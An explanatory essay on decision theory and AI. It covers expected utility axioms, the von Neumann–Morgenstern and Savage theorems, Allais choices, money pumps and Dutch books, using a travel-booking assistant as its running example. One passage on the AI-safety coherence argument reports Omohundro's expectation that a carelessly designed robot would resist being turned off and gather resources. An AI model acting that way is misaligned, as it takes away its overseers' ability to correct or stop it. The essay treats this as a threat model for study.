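# Coherent preferences in AI systems: whether designers can produce them, and whether coherence makes them beneficial

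## Preferences, utility and the two questions about AI

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and preferences affect its choices. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Decision theorists call an agent's preferences coherent when they fit together well enough for an observer to describe the agent as maximising expected utility, which is the average of how much the agent values each possible result, weighted by that result's probability. Economists have used this idea as their model of a rational person since the 1940s. In the 2000s, people who worried about future artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it to try to predict the behaviour of machines that nobody had built yet.

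This raises the questions of whether designers can produce an AI system with coherent preferences and whether such a system would be beneficial. Even if designers can produce one, it might not be beneficial, because perfectly coherent preferences can still be preferences for something harmful.

### A travel assistant and three trips

A software assistant that books journeys from London to Edinburgh might rank three trips: a direct flight (A), a train (B) and an overnight coach (C). Each trip is an outcome, one way things may turn out. The assistant prefers A to B if it is disposed to book A when offered both. "Preference" here means only this disposition, which leaves open whether the assistant has feelings or conscious views about the trips.

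According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, while the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists identifies preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. The revealed preference definition is more practical for studying machines, because researchers can test for such dispositions without first settling what goes on inside the machine. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, looked for stable dispositions to choose in 20 language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, and made the models carry out the tasks they had picked. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, mostly relied on stated preferences. They described two states of the world and required the model to name the one it would prefer.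 A model's stated preferences may not match what it does, so the two methods can give different results for the same model.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If only the ranking matters, the three trips could be numbered 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 2 and 1. Under uncertainty, the gaps between the numbers matter too. Suppose the flight is full and the assistant can join a waiting list that gives it a seat with probability 0.5; if no seat comes up, only the coach is left. The waiting list is a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The assistant could instead book the train now, for certain. We can't predict which it will choose just from knowing that it ranks A above B above C.

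Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the missing distance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains with three holiday destinations. Give the best trip a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Then vary the chance of a seat on the flight until the assistant is indifferent between the waiting list and the train. If that happens at a chance of 0.7, the train has a utility of 0.7. The expected utility of any lottery is then the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

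EU(waiting list) = 0.5 × u(A) + 0.5 × u(C) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Since 0.5 is less than 0.7, an assistant that maximises expected utility books the train. Another assistant might rank the trips in the same order but be indifferent at 0.4. It would join the waiting list, and neither assistant would be making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a similar example, in which a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry without an umbrella is best, carrying one is second best, and getting wet is worst. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, the walker should take the umbrella, but if they are 8, 4 and 2, which keeps the same order, the walker should leave it at home.

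The starting point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The assistant would make the same bookings if its utilities for the three trips were 30, 27 and 20 instead of 1, 0.7 and 0. Nobody can therefore compare the assistant's 0.7 with a customer's 0.7, or add the two, without a further assumption about how their scales relate.

### Three uses of the word "coherence"

In decision theory, coherence means obeying the axioms of expected utility theory, a short list of conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. These two axioms concern rankings, and the rest concern lotteries. Some authors require less for coherence. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, which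 is enough for a numerical ranking but not for expected utility, and they examine separately how models value lotteries.

A second use concerns consistency, meaning that the agent gives the same answer when a question is repeated, reordered or reworded. Language models can be inconsistent in ways that a person seldom would be, such as favouring whichever option comes first. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a simple check for this bias. If a model is indifferent between two options and has no such bias, it should give each label half the probability, and researchers can read those probabilities directly from the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' preferences and values also shift substantially with the context in which they are deployed, and that these shifts are structured rather than random. Repeating a question many times in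 one context would therefore not reveal them.

In the third use, an agent is coherent if a single goal describes its behaviour well over a long time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines a suggestion by the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent in this sense. The paper splits a model's error into squared bias, which comes from a steady tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance. If squared bias is 3 and variance is 1, the error is 4 and the error-incoherence is a quarter. A model that picks the same wrong option on every attempt has an error-incoherence of zero. The measure does not test whether the model's preferences satisfy any axiom, and it captures long-term pursuit of a goal only indirectly, through steadiness across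 attempts.

An agent can be coherent in one of these ways and fail in another. Suppose the travel assistant prefers the flight to the train, the train to the coach and the coach to the flight, and gives these answers every time, however the questions are worded. Its answers are consistent but violate transitivity. Averaging can also hide inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues swap the order of the options and pool the answers, which is a sensible way to cancel out position effects, but pooled answers can form a transitive ranking even when individual answers still flip.

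The axioms also don't require a lasting aim. The research group AI Impacts points out, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that people who pay an airline to take them away and then pay again to come home have not been fooled, because they wanted the whole trip. An agent may likewise have preferences over entire histories, in which case behavior that looks aimless from outside can be what it ranks highest. Conversely, an agent can have a lasting aim and still break an axiom. An assistant could keep a customer's travel costs under a budget for a year while having circular preferences among three equally priced hotels.

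### The argument that brought coherence into AI safety

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Coherence became one of its subjects through an argument with four steps:

1. An agent with incoherent preferences is open to exploitation.
2. Capable agents will avoid exploitation.
3. So capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.
4. So everything depends on what their utility functions contain.

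The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on self-improving software, gave the whole argument in a September 2007 lecture, published that year as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*. He developed it in the paper *The basic AI drives* (2008). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, later explained the reasoning behind the first and third steps for general readers in the essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

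Earlier theorists had started from axioms and asked the reader to accept them as rational. Omohundro saw that this was hard to apply to machines, because nobody can assume that a system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms. He asked instead what a system would lose by breaking them. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and energy driving in a circle. In a later lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined exploitation as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the system's own values, so a system can be exploited even if nobody is swindling it. In Yudkowsky's version, a diner pays a cent to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. The diner ends with the original slice and one cent less. This is a dominated strategy, because the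 diner could have kept both the slice and the cent, and prefers that outcome.

For the second step Omohundro appealed partly to competition. Rivals have a motive to find an agent's irrationalities and exploit them for money, and natural selection similarly removes harmful behaviour. Both pressures act only on the weaknesses that circumstances expose. He recalled a bird that spent a month attacking its own reflection in a car bumper, a hazard its ancestors had never met. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for weaknesses in advance, and it would have an incentive to remove every one that didn't take too many resources to fix. Yudkowsky conceded that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems, but added that if humans cannot spot a powerful machine's mistakes, the machine will look coherent to them anyway.

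The third step applies to any kind of system, from neural networks to theorem provers. Yudkowsky illustrates the "as if" in this step with a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Someone could work out a consistent price per life from his spending, even if he would find it shocking to think of one. Omohundro went further, arguing that self-improving systems would come to write their goals down explicitly as utility functions.

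These arguments don't determine what a coherent agent wants. The diner with circular tastes could make them coherent by adopting any of six orderings of the three toppings, and Yudkowsky's argument favours none of them. Omohundro therefore called the choice of utility function "the critical issue for us now", and compared designers to people in stories who get exactly what they ask a genie for. His paper opens with a chess-playing robot. He expected that, unless its makers designed it very carefully, the robot would resist being turned off and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. If the first three steps hold, AI systems will become coherent whether or not anybody designs them to be. Under the fourth, designers still have to choose what those systems want.

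### What a designer can change

Designers can intervene in a system's architecture, in its training and at the moment of use. Architecture here means how the system scores its options and chooses among them. A travel assistant built the classical way would store a utility for each trip and a separate estimate of how likely each outcome is. It would multiply utilities by probabilities, add the results and choose the option with the highest total, which makes it coherent by construction, at least over the options it can score. A language model has no stored table of utilities. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* treats these probabilities as a stand-in for utilities. The model's answers also depend on the rule for picking a token. The same input should give the same answer if the software always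 picks the most probable token, but answers can vary between attempts if it draws at random according to the probabilities.

The training signal is the feedback that shapes a system's behaviour. Developers of language models commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will rate highly, and then adjust the first model to score well on those predictions. Mazeika and colleagues warn against treating the reward model as the assistant's own utility function. The training signal influences what a model comes to prefer, but researchers can only find out what it does prefer by testing the trained model. Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences directly, by training it so that its utilities moved towards the values of a citizen assembly.

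When a system is in use, a designer can still write its instructions and decide how much it reasons before it answers. An assistant with more reasoning time can compare all three trips before choosing one. Instructions can clarify the task, but they can also change the model's judgements. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports that context changed models' judgements about trading off harms, self-preservation and fairness between groups, while answers to questions with an objective basis stayed stable. Even the context meant to be neutral produced a distinct set of judgements rather than an average of those from the other contexts. A company that deploys a model may therefore change its preferences without intending to.

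Any of these interventions can change how coherent a system's preferences are, what the system prefers, or both. For example, training the travel assistant to give the same ranking whichever trip comes first on the list makes its preferences more coherent, while training it to favour cheaper trips changes what it prefers.

### Beneficial to whom

A beneficial system here means one that is good for the people it affects, such as the customer, the other passengers and the residents under the flight path. What is good for them may not be what the system prefers, and the word "utility" makes the two easy to confuse. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used it for pleasure or happiness, and the philosopher John Broome uses it for what is objectively better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary decision theorists typically use it only for a measure of the agent's preferences.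 Those preferences may be generous, so someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners can maximise expected utility as well as any miser. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis similarly holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what it could ultimately want.

Suppose the travel assistant ranks the flight first because the airline pays its maker the largest commission, the train second because the railway pays somewhat less, and the coach last because the coach company pays nothing. The utilities are still 1, 0.7 and 0, so the calculations above don't change. A tester who checked only whether the choices were consistent would find no cycles, no missing comparisons and no dependence on wording, even though the customer was overpaying. A competing assistant that sometimes contradicted itself but usually booked what the customer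 would have picked would be better.

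## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The travel assistant's utility of 0.7 for the train depends on the assumption that the assistant values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities. An assistant could rank the flight above the train and the train above the coach but judge every booking by its worst possible outcome instead. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with conditions on preferences, which textbooks now usually give as four axioms. None of the axioms refers to utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if it were averaging utilities.

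### The four axioms

Below, X, Y and Z are outcomes or lotteries. X ≽ Y means the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X, and X ~ Y means it is indifferent. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

Completeness rules out missing comparisons. For all X and Y:

X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about whether an agent should always be able to compare very different outcomes, such as two more people in the world learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone might have no preference between these outcomes, and still have none if the new readers also got a free book. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists after a small improvement to one option. By contrast, someone who was indifferent between the original outcomes would prefer the option with the book.

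Transitivity rules out circular rankings:

If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker who violates this axiom. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

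Continuity requires that a good enough chance of something better can make up for a risk of something worse:

If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then for some p between 0 and 1, pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y

Suppose X is gaining $10, Y is gaining nothing and Z is dying. Someone who refuses every gamble with any chance of death violates continuity, because no probability makes a gamble between X and Z exactly as good as Y. Many people think they would refuse, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. Some philosophers still reject the axiom. Bartha and DesRoches (2021) do without it in a formal version of the precautionary principle, which gives avoiding catastrophe priority over other goals. Stefánsson (2024) objects that such a theory overreacts to trivial differences when the harm to be avoided comes in degrees.

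Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of the same third thing leaves their order unchanged. For every Z and every p above 0:

X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z

The assistant that judges a booking by its worst possible result violates independence. It prefers the flight to the train, but if each comes with a 50% risk of ending up on the coach, it is indifferent, because the coach is then the worst possible result of both bookings.

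### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them, including lotteries whose prizes are tickets for further lotteries. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all X and Y:

X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y)

Any other function v that represents the same preferences must equal a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any number. The agent must have preferences over all of the lotteries, so a tester who checks a limited number of choices may find a violation but cannot prove there are none.

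An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Its preferences are complete because any two expected utilities can be compared, and transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive. Continuity holds because a weighted average moves smoothly from one end to the other as the weights change. Independence holds because the expected utilities of pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z both contain the term (1 − p)EU(Z), which cancels when the agent compares them.

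The harder half starts from the axioms and builds the utility function. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, and the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) both do it by expressing everything in terms of the best and worst outcomes:

1. Find the best outcome, A, and the worst, C. Both exist because the list of outcomes is finite and the ranking has no gaps or cycles. If the agent is indifferent between A and C, it is indifferent between all outcomes, and a utility of 0 for each of them will do. Otherwise set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.
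2. Match each outcome X with a mixture of A and C. By continuity, some chance of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good as X. Only one chance fits, because independence makes a larger chance of A strictly better. Let u(X) be that chance.
3. Take any lottery and replace each outcome with its matching mixture. By independence, no replacement makes the lottery better or worse. In the end only A and C remain, and the total chance of A is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility. That sum is the expected utility of the original lottery.
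4. Compare any two lotteries by their total chances of A. The agent prefers the one with the larger chance, which is the one with the higher expected utility.

The same matching shows why u is unique apart from its scale. Suppose v also represents the preferences. Since X is exactly as good as its mixture of A and C, v must give both the same value:

v(X) = u(X)·v(A) + (1 − u(X))·v(C) = [v(A) − v(C)]·u(X) + v(C)

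So v is u multiplied by the positive number v(A) − v(C), with v(C) added.

Li wrote the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every inference. The computer doesn't check whether the axioms are well chosen, and the paper's continuity axiom is too strong. It applies even when the middle lottery is exactly as good as the best one, and then requires some mixture of the best and the worst to be better than the best. Independence makes that impossible, so only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy all of Li's axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia's wording above avoids the problem.

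### A worked comparison

For the travel assistant, u(A) = 1 for the flight, u(B) = 0.7 for the train and u(C) = 0 for the coach. Suppose every train and flight is now full, and the customer can join only one waiting list. The flight list offers a 50% chance of a seat and the train list a 60% chance, with the coach as the fallback in both cases:

EU(flight list) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50

EU(train list) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42

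The assistant joins the flight list, even though the train list is more likely to keep the customer off the coach. A train seat is worth as much to the assistant as a 70% chance of the flight. By step 3 of the proof, a 60% chance of a train seat is therefore worth as much as a 42% chance of the flight, which is less than the 50% chance the flight list offers. On the alternative scale of 30, 27 and 20, the flight list's total is still higher, at 25 against 24.2. The assistant would choose the train list only if its utility for the train rose above 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

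### The Allais choices

Independence is the axiom that people most often dispute. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that violates it and that many people find sensible. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) analyses a version with two separate decisions about money:

- 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000
- a 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000

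Many people prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Either preference alone is compatible with expected utility, but no utility function fits both. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000), which is true of anyone to whom the extra 1,000 matters little. The second requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. Together the preferences violate independence, because the 25% and 20% gambles are the certain 3,000 and the 80% gamble, each mixed with a 75% chance of nothing.

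Researchers disagree about how common the pattern is. Blavatskyy and colleagues (2023) surveyed 143 experiments and found evidence of it in 78% of them, according to *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026). McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) replied that random errors can produce the same evidence. Dividing all the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so errors tip more people's choices. Even if everyone were trying to maximise expected utility, 80% of people could choose the certain 3,000 while only 55% choose the 25% chance of it. McGranaghan and colleagues also asked people to put a value on the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect.

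Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that such valuations are a poor test, because under similar assumptions about errors almost any average valuation is compatible with expected utility. They propose counting a violation only when the majority changes sides, which does not happen in the example of 80% and 55%. By this standard, 41% of the 143 experiments show the Allais pattern and 7% show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, each pattern appears 10% of the time. The effect therefore seems real, but it depends heavily on the prizes and probabilities the experimenter picks.

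Some people defend the Allais choices by appealing to regret. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 3,000 may feel much worse than winning nothing when the alternative was also unlikely to win. The philosopher John Broome suggests that if this difference matters, the description of the outcome should include it. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* develops a version of this idea in which each outcome includes what the agent would have received if it had chosen differently. The choices then satisfy independence, because the two ways of winning nothing are different outcomes.

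With enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, anyone could use this defence to excuse any violation of any axiom. Gustafsson would limit that freedom by counting two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This rule prevents convenient relabelling, but applying it requires judging which differences an agent may reasonably care about, and the four axioms don't determine that.

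Lara Buchak (2013) defends the Allais choices without redescribing the outcomes. In her theory, winning nothing is equally bad in every gamble, but how much it counts against a gamble depends partly on the gamble's other possible outcomes. Agents can differ in how willing they are to accept a risk of something bad for a chance of something good. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) propose a rival theory in which an agent's attitude to risk can vary with how much is at stake. An agent that follows either theory may violate independence on principle rather than by miscalculation.

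The statistician Leonard Savage took the opposite view. According to *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021), he regarded the axioms as rules that people should follow, just as they should follow logic, so he corrected his own first reaction to Allais's choices.

### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the probabilities, as it might with a fair coin. But a mountaineer deciding whether to climb has to judge for herself how likely bad weather is. In 1954 Savage published a theorem for choices of this kind, which derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

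Savage's agent chooses between acts. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, as a bet on a horse race assigns a payoff to every possible winner. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle, under which an agent comparing two acts should ignore the states in which they have the same outcome. In Pawitan and Lee's example, someone who prefers a bet that pays $100 if horse A wins to one that pays $100 if horse B wins should also prefer a $100 bet on "A or C" to a $100 bet on "B or C". Horse C makes no difference because both bets pay $100 if it wins.

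Preferences between bets reveal which events the agent considers more likely. If the travel assistant would rather stake a prize on the train being late than on a coin landing heads, it treats lateness as more probable than heads. This inference requires that the size of the prize doesn't affect the comparison and that the prize is worth the same whether or not the train is late, so Savage has axioms for both. Another axiom ensures that there are events with probabilities as low as needed, such as long runs of heads. An observer could then narrow the assistant's probability of lateness down to a single number by seeing how it ranks bets on lateness against bets on combinations of coin tosses. Savage then used the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to obtain the utilities.

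The drawback is that the agent must have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including nonsensical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if "drinking lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, there must be an act that produces it when the weather is cold.

### What the theorem leaves open

An agent can satisfy the axioms without calculating utilities. Suppose a program stores the numbers 10, 5.01 and 1 for the flight, the train and the coach. To score a lottery, it raises each number to the power of that outcome's probability and multiplies the results. The flight list scores 3.16 and the train list 2.63. Since 5.01 is 10 to the power of 0.7, each score is 10 to the power of the lottery's expected utility, and the program always makes the same choices as the travel assistant. An engineer who found no utilities being averaged inside a system would therefore not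 have shown that its preferences were incoherent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* make a similar point about Savage's theorem. The probabilities and utilities it derives from an agent's preferences may not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, though the notes suggest that the best explanation of why they fit those preferences is that they are.

The theorem also doesn't restrict what the agent values. An outcome can include whether the agent has told a lie, for example, and a coherent agent would remain just as coherent if all its preferences were reversed.

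The theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. This equivalence doesn't give anyone a reason to obey the axioms, so people who make the Allais choices can accept the proof and keep their preferences. The axioms concern preferences at a single moment and involve no trades, so the theorem cannot show that violators lose anything. Showing that they do would require a separate argument about the offers they would accept.

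## Money pumps and Dutch books

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose it money whatever happens. Philosophers use money pumps to defend the axioms about preferences, and Dutch books to defend the rules of probability. Both defenses depend on assumptions about how the agent responds to offers.

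### Three trades in a circle

Suppose the travel assistant prefers the flight to the train, the train to the coach and the coach to the flight, and has a small budget for swapping tickets. It starts with a flight ticket, and a dealer offers three swaps at a penny each:

| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flight | coach | 1p |
| 2 | coach | train | 2p |
| 3 | train | flight | 3p |

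The assistant accepts every swap because it prefers the new ticket even after paying the penny. It ends up with its original flight ticket and 3p less. The dealer can then start again, and a thousand rounds would cost the assistant £30.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a job candidate who has circular preferences among three contracts. The candidate slips the dean $20 for each change of contract and ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

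An agent could avoid the pump if it preferred the coach to the flight but would never pay anything to take the coach instead. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers one option would give up some amount, however small, of money or something else they care about to get it.

Some preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose the assistant prefers the flight to the train but is indifferent between the coach and either of them. Gustafsson's method creates a cycle by making two of the options slightly worse. A small enough fee on the flight leaves it better than the train but makes it worse than the coach, because the fee breaks the tie. An even smaller fee on the coach leaves it better than the flight with its fee but makes it worse than the train. The assistant then has cyclic preferences, because it prefers the flight with its fee to the train,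 the train to the coach with its fee, and the coach with its fee to the flight with its fee. This only works if any fee breaks a tie. If the assistant still lacks a preference after a small fee is added, the lack of preference behaves like a preferential gap, and the money pump for preferential gaps needs further assumptions.

### An agent that looks ahead

The three swaps work on an agent that judges each offer as if no other would follow. Suppose instead that the assistant knows the dealer's whole plan, including that the offers stop as soon as it refuses one. It can then reason backwards from the last swap:

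- It would accept the third swap, and finish with the flight and 3p less.
- Accepting the second swap therefore leads to the flight and a loss of 3p, while refusing it leaves the assistant with the coach and a loss of 1p. It prefers the coach, so it would refuse.
- Accepting the first swap therefore gets it the coach for 1p, which it prefers to the flight.

The assistant takes the first swap and refuses the second. It has paid a penny for something it prefers to its original ticket, so the pump has failed.

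Gustafsson accepts this reply to the simple pump. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality, so he wants a pump that works on an agent that knows everything the dealer knows. In his "upfront" pump, the dealer asks for the money first:

1. The assistant can pay a penny to keep its flight ticket and end the dealing.
2. If it refuses, the dealer offers the train in exchange for the flight, and stops if the assistant accepts.
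3. If it refuses again, the dealer offers the coach in exchange for the flight.

The assistant would take the coach at the third offer, so its choice at the second is between the train and the coach, and it would take the train. Its choice at the first offer is then between the flight minus a penny and the train, so it pays the penny. It could have kept the flight for free by refusing all three offers, but it knows that it wouldn't refuse them. If the assistant would still have the same cyclic preferences after a small gain in money, a longer series of offers can make it pay over $1,000,000.

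Gustafsson also considers a pump in which the dealer repeats offers that the agent has refused. In that pump, the agent has to predict what it would do after making a mistake, when it would have less reason to trust its later choices. The upfront pump avoids this problem because every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the dealing, so the assistant only needs to trust itself as long as it has made no mistakes.

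A more cautious agent might refuse any offer that could leave it with a result it would never pick from the full set of options. The flight minus a penny is such a result, since the options also include the flight for free. Gustafsson replies that the backward reasoning still applies to this agent. He also describes a pump with random draws in which this rule cannot help, because accepting and refusing the first offer both lead to results that it rules out.

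### A pump for independence

The Allais choices also expose an agent to a pump. Suppose an agent prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. It has a 25% chance of winning a ticket, and the ticket has an 80% chance of paying 4,000. Overall, this is a 20% chance of 4,000. Gustafsson's independence pump then has two offers, one before the draw for the ticket and one after it:

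```
Offer 1: pay a penny so that there is no Offer 2?
|
|-- Pay ------ draw --- 25%: 80% chance of 4,000, minus a penny
|                   \-- 75%: nothing, minus a penny
|
\-- Refuse --- draw --- 25%: Offer 2: swap the ticket for 3,000?
                    |          |-- Swap: 3,000 for certain
                    |          \-- Keep: 80% chance of 4,000
                    \-- 75%: nothing
```

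If the agent wins the ticket and hears Offer 2, it will swap the ticket for a certain 3,000, which it prefers. So if it refuses Offer 1, it has a 25% chance of 3,000. It prefers a 20% chance of 4,000, so it pays the penny to keep that chance. An agent that refused both offers would have the same chance of 4,000 and would be a penny richer whatever the result of the draws.

Someone who makes the Allais choices might say that it is sensible to pay a penny to restrict their own later choices. Gustafsson agrees that paying can be rational for an agent with such preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves because they leave the agent unable to rely on its own later choices.

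This pump only works against agents whose preference reverses. The assistant that judges each booking by its worst possible result becomes indifferent between the flight and the train once each carries a 50% risk of the coach. To turn this indifference into a reversal, Gustafsson would add a fee to the flight that is too small to make it worse than the train. He then assumes that a lottery becomes worse when one of its possible outcomes becomes worse, which makes the flight lottery worse than the train lottery. But this assistant would reject that assumption, because the fee doesn't affect the lottery's worst outcome. The case against the assistant therefore depends more on the assumption about lotteries than on the pump.

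Gustafsson describes his argument for continuity as almost a money pump. Suppose the person who refuses every gamble with any chance of death holds a gamble that pays $10 but carries a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. They will pay $5 to remove that risk, and they would also pay $5 to remove a risk a trillion times smaller. The dealer gets $5 for removing almost no risk, but the buyer does become slightly safer, and Gustafsson concedes that this may be a less compelling sign of irrationality.

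### What the pumps assume

In all of these pumps the agent accepts every trade it prefers, its preferences stay the same throughout, and someone is able to offer the trades. The pumps differ in how far the agent looks ahead:

| Pump | Preferences it exploits | How the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | a cycle | judges each trade as if it were the last |
| Upfront | a cycle | knows all the offers and reasons backwards from the last |
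| Independence | a preference that reverses when both options are mixed with the same third thing | knows all the offers and the odds of the draw, and reasons backwards |

Gustafsson only requires that the trades be possible. He thinks whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet, so it doesn't matter if no dealer ever turns up. He also says his argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. Omohundro's argument about AI does depend on their being likely to have bad effects, because a machine has a reason to repair a weakness only if it expects to lose more from the weakness than from repairing it.

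The trades in a money pump may not even be possible. Suppose a traveller prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative were climbing, though not if it were Rome. Staying at home is then a different outcome in each choice, so a dealer may not be able to trade her around the cycle. Gustafsson would include cowardice in the descriptions of the outcomes, then look for a cycle among the outcomes as redescribed.

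### Sticking to a plan

The assistant could avoid paying in the upfront pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Refusing is difficult at the last offer, when the dealer offers the coach and the assistant prefers it to the flight it holds. Gustafsson examines several ways it might still refuse.

The assistant might act against its own preference. Gustafsson answers that the preference already takes into account everything the assistant cares about, so it has no reason left to refuse the last offer. The plan was attractive because it was better than paying a penny, but the penny is no longer at stake by then.

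The agent might change its preferences when it adopts the plan and come to like the flight best. It then keeps the penny, but only because its preferences are no longer cyclic. Gustafsson calls this "a victory for money-pump arguments".

The assistant might make itself unable to accept the later offers. Gustafsson replies that the original problem did not include this option. If the problem does include it, the dealer can make it expensive enough that the assistant would rather not use it. This seems right as a point about rationality, but it is less helpful for predicting how machines will behave, because an engineer can write software that cannot depart from a stored plan. Such software would keep its penny despite its circular preferences.

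Finally, the assistant might care about keeping to its plans, or about not being exploited. "The coach, after breaking my plan" would then be a worse outcome than "the flight, as planned". Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about such things for their own sake, because a past decision is not in itself a reason to stick to it, and a lost chance to keep the flight for free is a sunk cost. This is his most debatable answer, because it restricts what an agent may want. He acknowledges that a purely formal approach to decision theory would not do this.

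Other critics say that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers could catch even a coherent agent. Suppose a dealer keeps offering more money, but anyone who accepts every offer has to give all the money back and pay a fee. Each offer looks worth accepting. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require a forward-looking agent to accept every offer, because the agent would foresee the loss and refuse the first one. Wherever the agent stops, though, it could have had more by stopping later. He therefore treats it as a sign of irrationality when an agent pays for something it could have kept, but not when it misses out on a gain.

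### Dutch books

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. It will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells it both:

Result = 1.00 − (0.60 + 0.60) = −0.20

Exactly one of the tickets pays, so the agent loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If it gave each outcome a probability of 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 0.80, and the agent would pay out 1.00. In both cases the agent misprices the pair of tickets, which is certain to pay 1.00.

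Ramsey described the idea in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. They defended the rules that no probability is negative, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probability of either of two mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Anyone who breaks one of these rules is open to a Dutch book.

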